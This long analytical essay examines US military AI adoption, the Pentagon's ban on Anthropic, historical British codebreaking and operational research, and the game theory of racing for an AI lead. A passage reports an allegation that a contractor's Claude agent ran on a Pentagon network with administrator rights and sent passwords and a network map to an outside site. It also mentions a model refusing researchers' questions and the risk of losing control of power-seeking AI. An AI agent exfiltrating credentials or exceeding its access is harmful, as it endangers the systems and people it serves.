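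The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks broke down. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. He issued the formal decision on 3 March under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work.

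The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon under one of the laws, calling the decision unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government had to win only once for the ban to stand. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

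The Pentagon's case rests on the fear that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during a fight. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the Washington court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic had since fixed. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the version already installed on government systems, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

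Seventeen former national security officials, who served under both parties, argue in a court brief that the Pentagon decided on the ban first and found its reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warn that the ban could discourage other developers from building in safeguards, and point out that the Pentagon is still interested in Mythos.

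The dispute shows roughly how long it takes to replace one model with another. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven had moved "months ago". So about a tenth of the work still depended on Claude more than six months after the announcement. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that Claude remained in use for intelligence and for operations related to Iran until shortly before the Pentagon said it had stopped using it, according to Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*. Lauren Kahn of CSET told the BBC that removing a model takes a long time once other systems depend on it.

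Adding a model should be quicker than removing one, because the old model can keep working in the meantime. Michael thinks the real mistake was relying on any single model, since the leading company can change from month to month. With several approved vendors, the Pentagon could switch to the best model without starting the approvals again. The strategy also requires systems with replaceable parts. If both policies work, the next change of vendor could take much less than six months. But other vendors can't replace a model that only one company has, which is when a lead in AI would matter most.

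### Teaching a model secrets

So far the Pentagon has let commercial models read classified data but not train on it. If a model only reads a document, its access can be removed when a different user logs in. But a model may retain parts of a document it trains on, and its developers have no reliable way to ensure that it reveals them only to people authorized to see them.

The Pentagon is preparing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, that only company staff with clearances could see it, and that tests would begin with unclassified material. Such training could make models better at identifying targets and analysing intelligence, but a model could also reveal a secret agent's name to someone not authorised to know it. According to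 a daily.dev summary of the MIT Technology Review report, experts think the Pentagon can keep such secrets off the public internet but will find it harder to control what passes between departments with different clearances.

As with the weapons laboratories' prototype, the private data could make a lead last longer. But training on that data would add a step to every update. If a company releases a better model every few months, the Pentagon has to choose between retraining each new model and keeping an older one already trained on its data.

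A model can create new secrets even if it never trains on existing ones. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company that sells security products, gives the example of a model with access to records of maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments. If asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the model could combine these records into a list of the force's weak points that appears in none of them. Present rules label documents by what they contain, so they don't easily cover an answer that nobody has written before.

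The Pentagon hopes AI will also help classify information. On 5 October Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to begin within 180 days, of a set of Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment. Hundreds of officials now decide what is secret, using outdated programs, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) reports that the tools would become the single reference for these decisions if the trial succeeds. Josh Wallin of CNAS told Lawrence and Vincent that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI could misclassify material faster than people do, and that an enemy could work out a secret by combining many pieces of information that are harmless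 on their own.

### Whether China's forces wait less

Chinese forces are less likely than American ones to lose a model because a company objects to their plans, since Beijing probably would not tolerate a public refusal like Anthropic's. But The Cipher Brief exaggerates the difference between the two countries when it claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. The Pentagon reached its May agreements with eight companies under its existing powers.

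Even after a government order, somebody still has to check the software, install it on isolated networks, connect it to old databases and train its users. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also keeps secrets from its own staff, and a government that fears leaks may compartmentalise them at least as strictly as the Pentagon does. The article's main example of adoption, which comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is DeepSeek's part in modernising military healthcare. That shows the PLA is willing to use commercial models, but a hospital system is a poor guide to how fast a model reaches a command network or a cyber unit.

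Open models give Chinese forces another way to avoid depending on vendors. A unit can copy a model such as DeepSeek's onto an isolated network and keep using it whatever the company later decides. American forces can do the same, and Michael said the May agreements included open-source providers for the first time. But AISI found that the best open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. An American unit that chose an open model to avoid disputes with vendors would give up much of the lead it hoped to use.

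Claims that the PLA adopts AI faster are therefore based mostly on what Beijing can order. The dates of PLA tenders, contracts and deliveries for particular models would be better evidence, because they would allow a comparison with ChatGPT's seven months. Without those dates, it is reasonable to expect fewer disputes over contract terms in China, but not to assume that the whole process is shorter.

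### Which checks a government could drop

Some of the American delay has no security benefit. If one office has tested a system at level 6, a second office gains little by repeating the same tests for the same use. Officials also classify documents needlessly, which keeps useful data from people who could safely read it. A determined government could remove much of this delay within months, and the strategy addresses both problems.

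The Pentagon can avoid the limits in Anthropic's contract by choosing another company, which speeds up adoption. But those limits were meant to protect citizens from surveillance and people on the battlefield from weapons that no human controls. Whether to keep them is a political decision about how the state may use AI, and the delay they cause is only one consideration.

Checks on software that crosses between networks protect against sabotage. In October WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet that several intelligence agencies use. The agent allegedly ran there for about two months with administrator privileges and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and there is no public evidence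 that anyone exploited the leak or reached a classified network. But Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently once moved to a classified one. Speeding up the review would help, but dropping it would give a rival a way across the air gap.

Testing protects against error, and compartments limit how much one spy or one careless answer can give away. AI makes both more important, because an agent can repeat a mistake on thousands of machines before anyone notices, and a model that can read every compartment is a more valuable target than any single analyst. These checks can still become quicker. Task Force Lexington had agents on a live network within about six months while keeping its sandbox and human supervision.

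The strategy accepts more risk than this. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means a model doing what its users intend. In a crisis, an official with enough authority could sign an approval in a day. The model would reach the network sooner, but it would still have any flaws that testing would have found, and the military would be relying on that network to fight.

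## Small technical teams in past wars

If a few experts can give a state a military advantage before its forces change, this has probably happened before. The usual examples come from Britain in the two world wars, when small groups of codebreakers and scientists worked for forces that were already fighting. Whether these examples support the claim depends on how many people the work took, how soon it affected the war, and how much the forces already had in place.

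### The Zimmermann telegram

In autumn 1914 the British Admiralty set up Room 40, a secret office that decoded German messages. 1914-1918-online's *Room 40* attributes much of its success to luck. Britain obtained three German naval codebooks within months: one from a merchant ship off Australia, one the Russians took from a ship aground in Estonia, and one a British trawler caught off the Dutch coast. By this account, Room 40 failed to detect a raid in December 1914 that killed more than 100 civilians in English ports. A month later it decoded plans for an attack on fishing boats at the Dogger Bank, and the British fleet sailed in time to surprise and beat the Germans.

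Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking section, had its most famous success with a telegram that the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent on 16 January 1917. It proposed that Mexico fight on Germany's side if the United States entered the war, and in return get back Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Three codebreakers worked on the message: Nigel de Grey, a publisher; William Montgomery, a translator of theology; and Dilly Knox, a classical scholar. The National Archives' *Transcription of Zimmermann message* (1917) dates from 19 February, about a month later. The Admiralty's whole Intelligence Division grew from 29 people to 206 during the war, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website.

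Britain then had to use the telegram without revealing how it had got it. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), by Foreign Office historians, explains that revealing this could have led Germany to change its codes, and the Americans might have guessed that Britain was intercepting their messages too. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded a slightly different version to Mexico, so Britain handed over that one to make it look as if the telegram had leaked in Mexico. President Wilson received it on 24 February. Some people thought it was a forgery until Zimmermann admitted sending it. The United States declared war on 6 April, 80 days after he had sent it.

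David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, thinks no other single decryption has mattered as much as that of the Zimmermann telegram. But on 3 February 1917, three weeks before Wilson saw the telegram, the United States had already broken off relations with Germany over its submarine attacks, so the decryption may only have hastened American entry into the war. Its military effect also took much longer than its political one, since American troops did not reach France in large numbers until 1918.

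### Reading the U-boats' messages

In the Second World War the German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. Polish mathematicians first broke it around 1932, and Poland shared their methods with Britain and France just before the war. The British continued the work at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, and gave the resulting intelligence the codename Ultra.

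Bletchley decrypted some German messages regularly from spring 1940, but British forces could not use them for a year. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992), a historian who had worked at Bletchley, attributes this to a lack of expertise and of secure procedures for passing the information on. He finds no substance in claims that the decrypts helped in the Battle of Britain.

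The Admiralty could quickly make use of Bletchley Park's break into naval Enigma because it already organised merchant ships into convoys and could radio them new courses. From June 1941 the codebreakers could read the U-boats' messages with little delay, and the Admiralty steered convoys around the waiting submarines. U-boat sinkings fell from 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June to 120,000 tons a month from July to December.

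That difference comes to about 970,000 tons over six months. Hinsley cites a higher estimate of 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, which allows for the growing number of U-boats at sea. About a third of that estimate therefore depends on how much losses would have grown without Ultra. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean in those months. Hinsley also credits Ultra with this move, because it had helped the British sink so many Axis supply ships there.

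The advantage lasted about eight months. At the start of February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a version of Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. Germany had not discovered that Britain was reading them. Its naval intelligence had investigated in 1941 and wrongly concluded that Enigma was safe. The British had needed about one month to act on the naval decrypts. If they had needed a year to prepare, as they had for the earlier decrypts, they would have lost the source before they could use it.

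The Allies lost 1,662 ships in 1942, according to the historian Colin Baxter's study of anti-submarine weapons. Their inability to read messages in the U-boats' new Enigma key explains only part of this, because for much of the year the U-boats hunted off the American coast, where many ships sailed alone. But when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, losses there rose steeply. After Bletchley broke the key in December, sinkings fell again until the end of February, even though more U-boats were on patrol. This pattern is the best evidence that decryption itself made a difference.

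By March 1943 there were too many U-boats for convoys to steer around, and German codebreakers were reading British convoy ciphers. Using this intelligence, 40 U-boats intercepted two convoys and sank 22 ships for the loss of one submarine. The Allies then turned the battle with more escorts, long-range aircraft, better radar and equipment that located U-boats by their radio signals. They used Ultra to direct these forces. In May Germany withdrew its submarines from the North Atlantic.

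By early 1945, Bletchley Park had about 9,000 staff and relied on large electromechanical machines, called bombes, to search for Enigma settings. A few mathematicians designed the methods, but intercepting, decrypting, translating and distributing the messages every day took thousands of people.

### How far codebreaking shortened the war

Hinsley argues that without Ultra the Allies might have had to postpone the 1944 invasion of France until 1946. In his account, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and U-boats would have delayed the build-up of troops and supplies in Britain. Meanwhile Germany would have finished its coastal defences and brought in new submarines and jet aircraft. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records his view that Ultra shortened the war by at least one year and perhaps by two. According to the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2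 'over-rated'*, the official history of British intelligence estimated two to four years.

The BBC article reports a more sceptical view from John Ferris, the authorised historian of GCHQ. He thinks Bletchley hastened victory, but by less than some of these estimates. He also points out that Germany was ahead in the intelligence war at first, because Britain protected its own messages badly.

Nobody can settle the dispute, because every estimate depends on what the other participants would have done. Hinsley admits this and asks what the Allies would have decided about the atomic bomb. The United States first used it three months after Germany surrendered. If the war in Europe had gone on for another year, atomic bombs might have ended it before the Allies had to launch a delayed invasion.

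More importantly, the two historians agree that intelligence cannot win a war by itself. Ferris told CNN that "you have to have force", as quoted by MyJoyOnline, and Hinsley's examples support this. In May 1941 the British knew the German plan for the invasion of Crete in detail and still lost the island, though they inflicted heavy losses. In August 1942 they knew Rommel's plan of attack at Alam Halfa but did not defeat him. He broke off the battle after two days, mainly because the British had used Ultra to sink so much of his fuel. At El Alamein that autumn they had about five times his strength in tanks and aircraft, which Hinsley considers more important than Ultra.

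### Changing the depth of an explosion

Britain also had scientists study how its forces used the weapons they already had, a field called operational research. In 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett set up a research section at RAF Coastal Command, which hunted U-boats from the air. Lancaster University describes a team of three physicists, three communications experts, four mathematicians and several biologists and physiologists.

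One of the physicists, E. J. Williams, asked why aircraft sank so few U-boats. Baxter reports that only two of 215 attacks up to May 1941 sank their target. The crews' depth charges (underwater bombs) exploded at 100 feet or deeper, roughly the depth a submarine could reach if its lookouts saw the aircraft coming. But a submarine that had dived that deep had also moved sideways, so the crew no longer knew where to aim. If the submarine was still on the surface, the charges exploded too far below it.

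Williams proposed to forget about the deep submarines and set the charges for 25 feet. About 40% of sightings were of U-boats on the surface or only just under it. If a shallow setting sank a quarter of those and none of the others, it would sink

0.4 × 0.25 = 10%

of all targets. The quarter is only an illustration, but Williams expected a result of that size. He predicted that shallower settings and more closely spaced charges would raise the success rate to between 10% and 20%.

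The Admiralty accepted his report in summer 1941, but took about a year to carry it out in full. Crews first changed the setting to 50 feet, though fuse errors made some charges explode at about 65. A setting of 25 feet needed new fuses, which did not come into general use until summer 1942. The popular story omits this delay. HistoryNet, for instance, writes that the change "instantly" made air attacks five times as lethal.

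The share of attacks that sank a U-boat rose from 7% in the second half of 1942 to 30% in July to October 1943. It's hard to tell how much of this rise was due to Williams. The early rate is uncertain because it comes from only two sinkings, and other things changed too. In 1942 Coastal Command began to fill its depth charges with Torpex, an explosive about 50% more powerful underwater. By 1943 its crews had trained much more, and Germany had ordered U-boats to stay on the surface and fight back, which made them easier targets. After the war Blackett recalled that captured crews thought Britain had a new explosive when it had only changed a setting, but Baxter points out that Britain did have a new explosive.

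The shallow setting was still necessary. The scientists estimated that a Torpex charge could sink a submarine within about 19 feet, so one that exploded at a depth of 100 feet would not have sunk a boat on the surface. Williams found a mistake that a more powerful explosive could not have corrected. But his forecast was too optimistic for 1942, and later results depended on many other people's work.

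### Jamming the bombers' beams

In June 1940 R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old physicist in British air intelligence, worked out that German bombers were finding their targets at night by following radio beams. A pilot heard dots on one side of the beam, dashes on the other and a steady tone in the middle. A second beam crossed the first near the target. Jones worked from little more than prisoners' remarks, captured equipment and a few decrypted messages. On 21 June he persuaded Churchill to take the threat seriously, and that night an RAF aircraft found the beams.

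The British began to jam the radio beams that guided German bombers, using hospital equipment that treated patients with radio waves. They then built transmitters that sent out extra dashes, so pilots could no longer find the middle of the beam. A specialised unit, No. 80 Wing, ran these countermeasures. The first defence was in operation within weeks because it needed only radio equipment and people who knew how to use it.

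The Germans could tell that somebody was interfering, and they already had a more accurate system, X-Gerät. Specialist crews used it to set fires that marked targets for the bombers behind them. On 14 November 1940 they led a raid on Coventry that killed more than 500 people. The British had jammers for the new system but tuned them to the wrong tone, so the German receivers filtered the signal out. The British corrected this and were better prepared for a third system in early 1941. The contest ended in May, when the German air force moved east for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

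Jamming probably saved lives, but nobody knows where the bombs would have fallen without it. Even with jamming, large targets such as London were easy to find on a clear night. Jones and his colleagues succeeded quickly and at little expense, but they had to repeat that success every few months.

### Radar and the atomic bomb

Radar also began with a small team. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and an assistant showed that a receiver on the ground could detect radio signals reflected by an aircraft. More than five years passed before radar helped to win the Battle of Britain. Engineers first had to build a chain of stations along the coast, and tests then showed that the stations' reports were out of date by the time they reached the fighters. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* explains that by 1937 the difficulty had shifted from the radar itself to using what it detected.

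The solution was the Dowding system, named after Hugh Dowding, the head of RAF Fighter Command. Radar crews and volunteer observers telephoned reports to control centres over dedicated lines. Staff in filter rooms compared the reports, corrected errors and plotted each raid on a map, and controllers then directed fighters towards it by radio. Germany also had working radar when the war began, so the invention alone gave Britain no lead. The system took years of building, training and exercises, which is consistent with the slow-integration argument.

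The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed factories above all. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion. More than 90% of the money went on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, and less than 10% on developing and making the weapons. Once the material existed, however, the bombs were quickly put to use. The United States tested one on 16 July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima three weeks later, using a type of bomber already in service and a crew that had trained for the mission.

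### What the successes had in common

| Case | People | Technical success | Effect on the war | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann telegram | Three codebreakers in a small office | February 1917 | The United States declares war in April 1917 | Diplomats and newspapers, but no large American army |
| Naval Enigma | A few mathematicians, later part of a staff of about 9,000 | June 1941 | Sinkings fall from July 1941 | Convoys and radio contact with them |
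| Depth charges | More than ten scientists | Mid-1941 | More U-boats sunk from 1942 | Aircraft, crews and the charges themselves |
| Navigation beams | One scientist, then a specialised RAF unit | June 1940 | Jamming within weeks | Radio equipment and operators |
| Radar | Two researchers, then a national network | February 1935 | Summer 1940 | Fighters, but no system for directing them by radar |
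| Atomic bomb | Nearly 130,000 | July 1945 | August 1945 | Bombers, but none of the factories |

The atomic bomb appears to be the fastest case in the table because its technical success came after most of the industrial work, which had taken about three years. For radar, nearly all the industrial work came after the technical success. A short delay between a breakthrough and its use is therefore weak evidence of speed unless the breakthrough itself required little industrial work.

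In the quick cases, someone with the power to act only had to change a decision. The Admiralty could reroute a convoy, and a mechanic could fit a new fuse. These large gains required no reorganisation, which supports the scarce-expert-labour argument. But in each case Britain was already at war and had spent years building the forces that acted on the information. When those forces were too weak, as in Crete, they lost despite good information.

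Secrecy mattered most in codebreaking, because a single change of code could end the advantage. It also limited how much the British could do with what they knew. The few officials who knew about Room 40 feared that if the navy tried to protect every threatened ship, Germany would guess that its codes had been broken. The Foreign Office historians write that during the First World War the British considered keeping their sources secret more important than using the information. Britain rarely relaxed its rules on Ultra, but in July 1942 it let staff in Cairo decrypt one important key themselves so that commanders in the desert would get the results sooner.

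It also helped that the enemy was slow to notice. German investigators blamed suspicious U-boat losses on British direction finding, and the crews blamed a new explosive. Like the centrifuge faults that Stuxnet caused, the losses had a plausible innocent explanation. Nobody could hide the jamming of a beam this way, so the Germans kept changing their methods. In *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, an official American study, Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) likewise described the whole campaign against the U-boats as "a continual interplay of measures and countermeasures". They doubted that any other conclusion would stay valid for long.

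### The teams that failed

These cases are famous because they worked, so they are poor evidence of how often such teams succeed. Four successes in eight attempts would suggest that a new team had an even chance, while four in eighty would suggest one chance in twenty. Nobody has counted the attempts, partly because people write fewer memoirs about failed projects and partly because governments kept many of them secret.

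Records of the anti-submarine war include some of the failures. At the start of the war, Coastal Command's main weapon against submarines was a 100-pound bomb. In December 1939 an aircraft dropped one on a British submarine by mistake, hit it squarely and broke four light bulbs. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, promoted a small armour-piercing bomb that the statistics didn't support. Philip Joubert, the head of Coastal Command, lost faith in the Torpex depth charge and pressed for a 600-pound bomb. Blackett's scientists thought the problem was poor aim, and photographs later showed that most charges fell about 60 yards ahead of the target. The 600-pound bomb sank one U-boat in 1943. There were capable experts on both sides of these arguments, and Coastal Command lost time by following the wrong ones.

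Some teams succeeded technically but did little for their own country. Poland's codebreakers read Enigma years before anyone else, but Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in about five weeks in 1939. The methods became valuable only once allies who could still fight used them. Besides the convoy ciphers, German codebreakers read the reports of the American military attaché in Cairo from January to June 1942, which helped Rommel win a major victory at Gazala. Accounts of war-winning experts seldom mention these successes because Germany lost.

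Secrecy can also bias the record in the other direction. Britain kept Ultra secret until the 1970s, so for nearly 30 years historians described its effects without knowing the cause. Records of other successes may still be in closed archives. But even a complete list of cases from the two world wars would come from long conflicts between states that had already mobilised. It would be much weaker evidence about peacetime, when a government with a new technical advantage may have no forces in action and no intention of using them.

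## How long a lead lasts, and what follows for racing

Even if a government can use advanced AI before reforming its forces, racing gains it little unless its lead lasts long enough to exploit. The usable window for any application is the length of the lead minus the time it takes to field. With a four-month lead, an application that takes one month to field has a window of three months, while one that needs five years of reform has none.

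The table below applies this to some American fielding times, using leads of four, seven and 24 months. AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of 24 months.

| Time to field a model | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (the Pentagon's target) | 3 months | 6 months | 23 months |
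| Six months (the Army's cyber agents) | None | 1 month | 18 months |
| Seven months (ChatGPT on GenAI.mil) | None | None | 17 months |
| Five years (reform of a whole service) | None | None | None |

AISI's range is only a rough guide to one state's lead over another. AISI measures from public release, but the NSA was using Mythos Preview before the public could. An agency that gets every model two months early adds two months to its lead. But a rival state may have better models than the ones anyone can download.

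A rival's AI may lag behind the leader's and still be good enough for what the rival wants to do. According to CNAS (2026), Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, so it recommends that analysts look at what those systems can do as well as how far they lag. If last year's model can break into a badly defended port, a newer model gives the leader little extra against that port.

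A short window is also more useful to an attacker than to a defender. If a war with the rival has a 4% chance of starting in any given year, the chance that it starts in a particular three-month window is about 1%. A state that only wants to defend itself will therefore probably not fight during its window, while a state that plans to attack can choose a date within it. A state can also use a short window for theft and spying, which don't require a war.

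### How a rival catches up

The fastest way to catch up is to steal the leading model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights, enough computers and skilled staff can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five within a few months. A successful theft could therefore end a two-year lead almost immediately.

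A rival can also use distillation, which means asking the leader's model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Some developers have already been accused of doing this through ordinary paid access. Keeping the best model from the public makes distillation harder but doesn't address the theft of model weights.

Even without either method, following may be easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader needs more resources for each step forward than others need to catch up. They add that better algorithms could offset this if each generation of AI helped design a more efficient successor.

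An early advantage in cyber operations could lengthen the lead. The leader could use its models to fix security flaws in its laboratories and to sabotage the rival's AI projects. A four-month lead would grow to seven months if sabotage delayed the rival by three. But a rival that is only a few months behind can attempt the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that fears domination to consider sabotaging the leader's data centres, or even bombing them.

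Leads can also grow through the economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower and found two broad outcomes. In one, technology spreads and the gap closes. In the other, the leader's AI products generate data that improve the next ones, and its profits pay for more infrastructure, until even a modest lead becomes overwhelming. For example, a 10% gap that shrinks by 30% a year is under 2% after five years, while one that grows by 30% a year reaches 37%. The simulations don't establish which outcome is more likely, but they suggest that a follower should respond early, while the gap is small.

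### What remains after the rival catches up

Some gains last only as long as the lead because they depend on doing something better than the rival. Once both sides have equally good models, the former leader no longer has better software for planning, forecasting or writing propaganda. It may still have better data or more skilled staff, but it could have built those up without leading in AI.

Other gains outlast the lead because the leader has already used its advantage to get something. A rival can't take back a stolen missile design, although it may change the missile. Convoys that avoided the U-boats in 1941 had already crossed safely when Germany later changed its Enigma machine. A state that repairs its own networks during its lead also keeps the repairs.

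Hidden access to a rival's networks lasts only until somebody finds it. If the leader plants access in 100 networks and the rival finds 5% of what remains each month, about 81 are left after four months. If the rival then gets an equally good model and starts finding 20% a month, about 14 are left at the end of the first year. These rates are made up, but AISI's search of its own platform showed that frontier models can find weaknesses that people had missed, so a rival that catches up should get better at finding intruders. Fourteen networks could still matter a lot if they included those of a port or an air-defence headquarters.

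The leader may not know which of its hidden access points in a rival's systems still work, since the rival could leave a compromised machine running and use it to feed the leader false information. Stolen documents are therefore the most dependable lasting gain. They are also the gain for which having the best model matters least, since Chinese hackers were already using Claude to spy on foreign organisations in 2025. A state should count stolen secrets as a benefit of its lead only if it could not have stolen them with an older model.

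### How large a lead domination needs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the owner of an AI system may need to be many levels ahead of a rival to have a decisive advantage, for instance at level 30 while the rival is at level 15. Supporters of racing often imagine that, at some level of AI, being one level ahead would be enough. If developers reach a new level every four months, a 15-level gap is a lead of five years. If AI systems made research ten times faster, the same gap would take only six months to open up.

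The levels are imaginary, but the calculation shows why so much depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, and that a government has no decisive advantage if it can't control its AI. Their argument is a good reason to fear an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that the leader's systems would be only slightly better than the rival's.

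In a LessWrong post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates several claims that supporters of racing tend to treat as one. AI might in principle be able to give a superpower a decisive advantage, but the United States might not be able to gain one soon enough. Even if it could, racing might not be its best choice once other countries reacted.

Mateusz also asks what the United States would do with a lead that fell short of domination. Software-only uses would most likely produce this kind of lead. It might give the country more bargaining power, or let it win a war with heavy losses, but supporters of racing seldom explain how the country would use either to shape the world's future. Mateusz worries that two rivals could race for domination, both fail, and end up in a standoff like the Cold War but with more dangerous weapons.

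### The payoffs of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their case in four payoff tables for two states, each of which either races or holds back. The table below combines them and gives one state's payoff in each situation.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
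| Doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing, in which both states race and end up worse off than if neither had. A RAND newsletter describes a study that also found that competition over AGI could be a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second row, the payoff when both race is lower because haste makes catastrophes more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, for example, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives. In the third row, the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. That payoff is no higher than the one for mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

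That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. In the third row, if the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

The case against racing therefore depends on the fourth row, where cooperation raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5. Each state now does best by doing what the other does. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is the better choice if

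5p > 3p + 1 × (1 − p),

which means that p has to be more than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on anything but the order of the payoffs, so the exact threshold means little. But it shows that a government would need some confidence in its rival before it held back.

### Adding an early software advantage

Suppose that software-only uses give a state that races alone an extra gain of e, and cost the state that held back the same amount. If both race, neither gets ahead, so that payoff stays the same. In the third row, any gain at all brings back the prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone now pays more than 3. In the fourth row, holding back is the better choice only if

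p > (1 + e)/3.

With e = 0.5, the government would have to think its rival at least as likely to hold back as to race. With e = 1, it would need to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would hold back. With e = 2, no level of confidence would be enough, because cooperation would have lost its advantage. Early software gains can therefore undo the argument against racing only if they are large compared with the benefits of cooperation.

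The gain that counts toward e is also smaller than the total benefit of military AI. If both states can translate intercepted messages faster whether or not they race, that benefit raises every payoff equally and doesn't affect the choice to race. A state that holds back from racing can still adopt existing models quickly. Only what it could gain by reaching a new capability first, and using it before the rival caught up, belongs in e. With a four-month lead and a seven-month wait for approval, that gain may be close to zero.

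Early software gains could also make war more likely, which reduces the benefit of racing. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which is stronger. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had compromised its systems, and both might go to war expecting to win. Software-only uses make this problem worse than a build-up of drones would, because they leave little for satellites to photograph.

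Besides war, Rendall and colleagues warn of two other dangers. The United States might start a race and lose it, or people might lose control of AI altogether, in which case no state would win. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. A few months of better hacking would be a poor reason to accept a noticeable increase in that risk.

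The remaining question is how likely the rival is to hold back. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public signs that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. China could be racing in secret, so this evidence isn't conclusive. But China's likelihood of holding back also depends on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one state starts racing, its rival becomes more likely to race too.

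### The reply from supporters of racing

Aschenbrenner's main reply is that a long lead gives a country time to make its AI safe. He thinks the United States could also use that position to lead the creation of international safety rules.

Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps in this plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and then either accept American rules or lose a confrontation without inflicting losses the United States couldn't bear. The American government would also have to make safety a priority, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power within the United States.

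A short lead is a further problem for the plan because a government can't use the same months for both caution and military advantage. If it has a four-month lead and delays its next model by three months to make it safe, it gets that model only one month before its rival. A use that takes a month to field would then have no window. With a two-year lead the government could do both, so Aschenbrenner's reply depends on getting the long lead he hopes for.

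Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in "Racing toward clarity", part of a collection by Kreps and colleagues. She and her colleagues ask whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than what follows. If it is, getting through it sooner could make the world more stable. But a race wouldn't necessarily make anything clearer as long as the important gains were in cyber operations and intelligence, which states keep secret.

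The strongest reason to race may be fear of what a rival would do with a short lead. A government that expected an attack on Taiwan within a year, for instance, could care more about the next few months than about lasting dominance. But there are other ways to keep a rival from exploiting such a lead.

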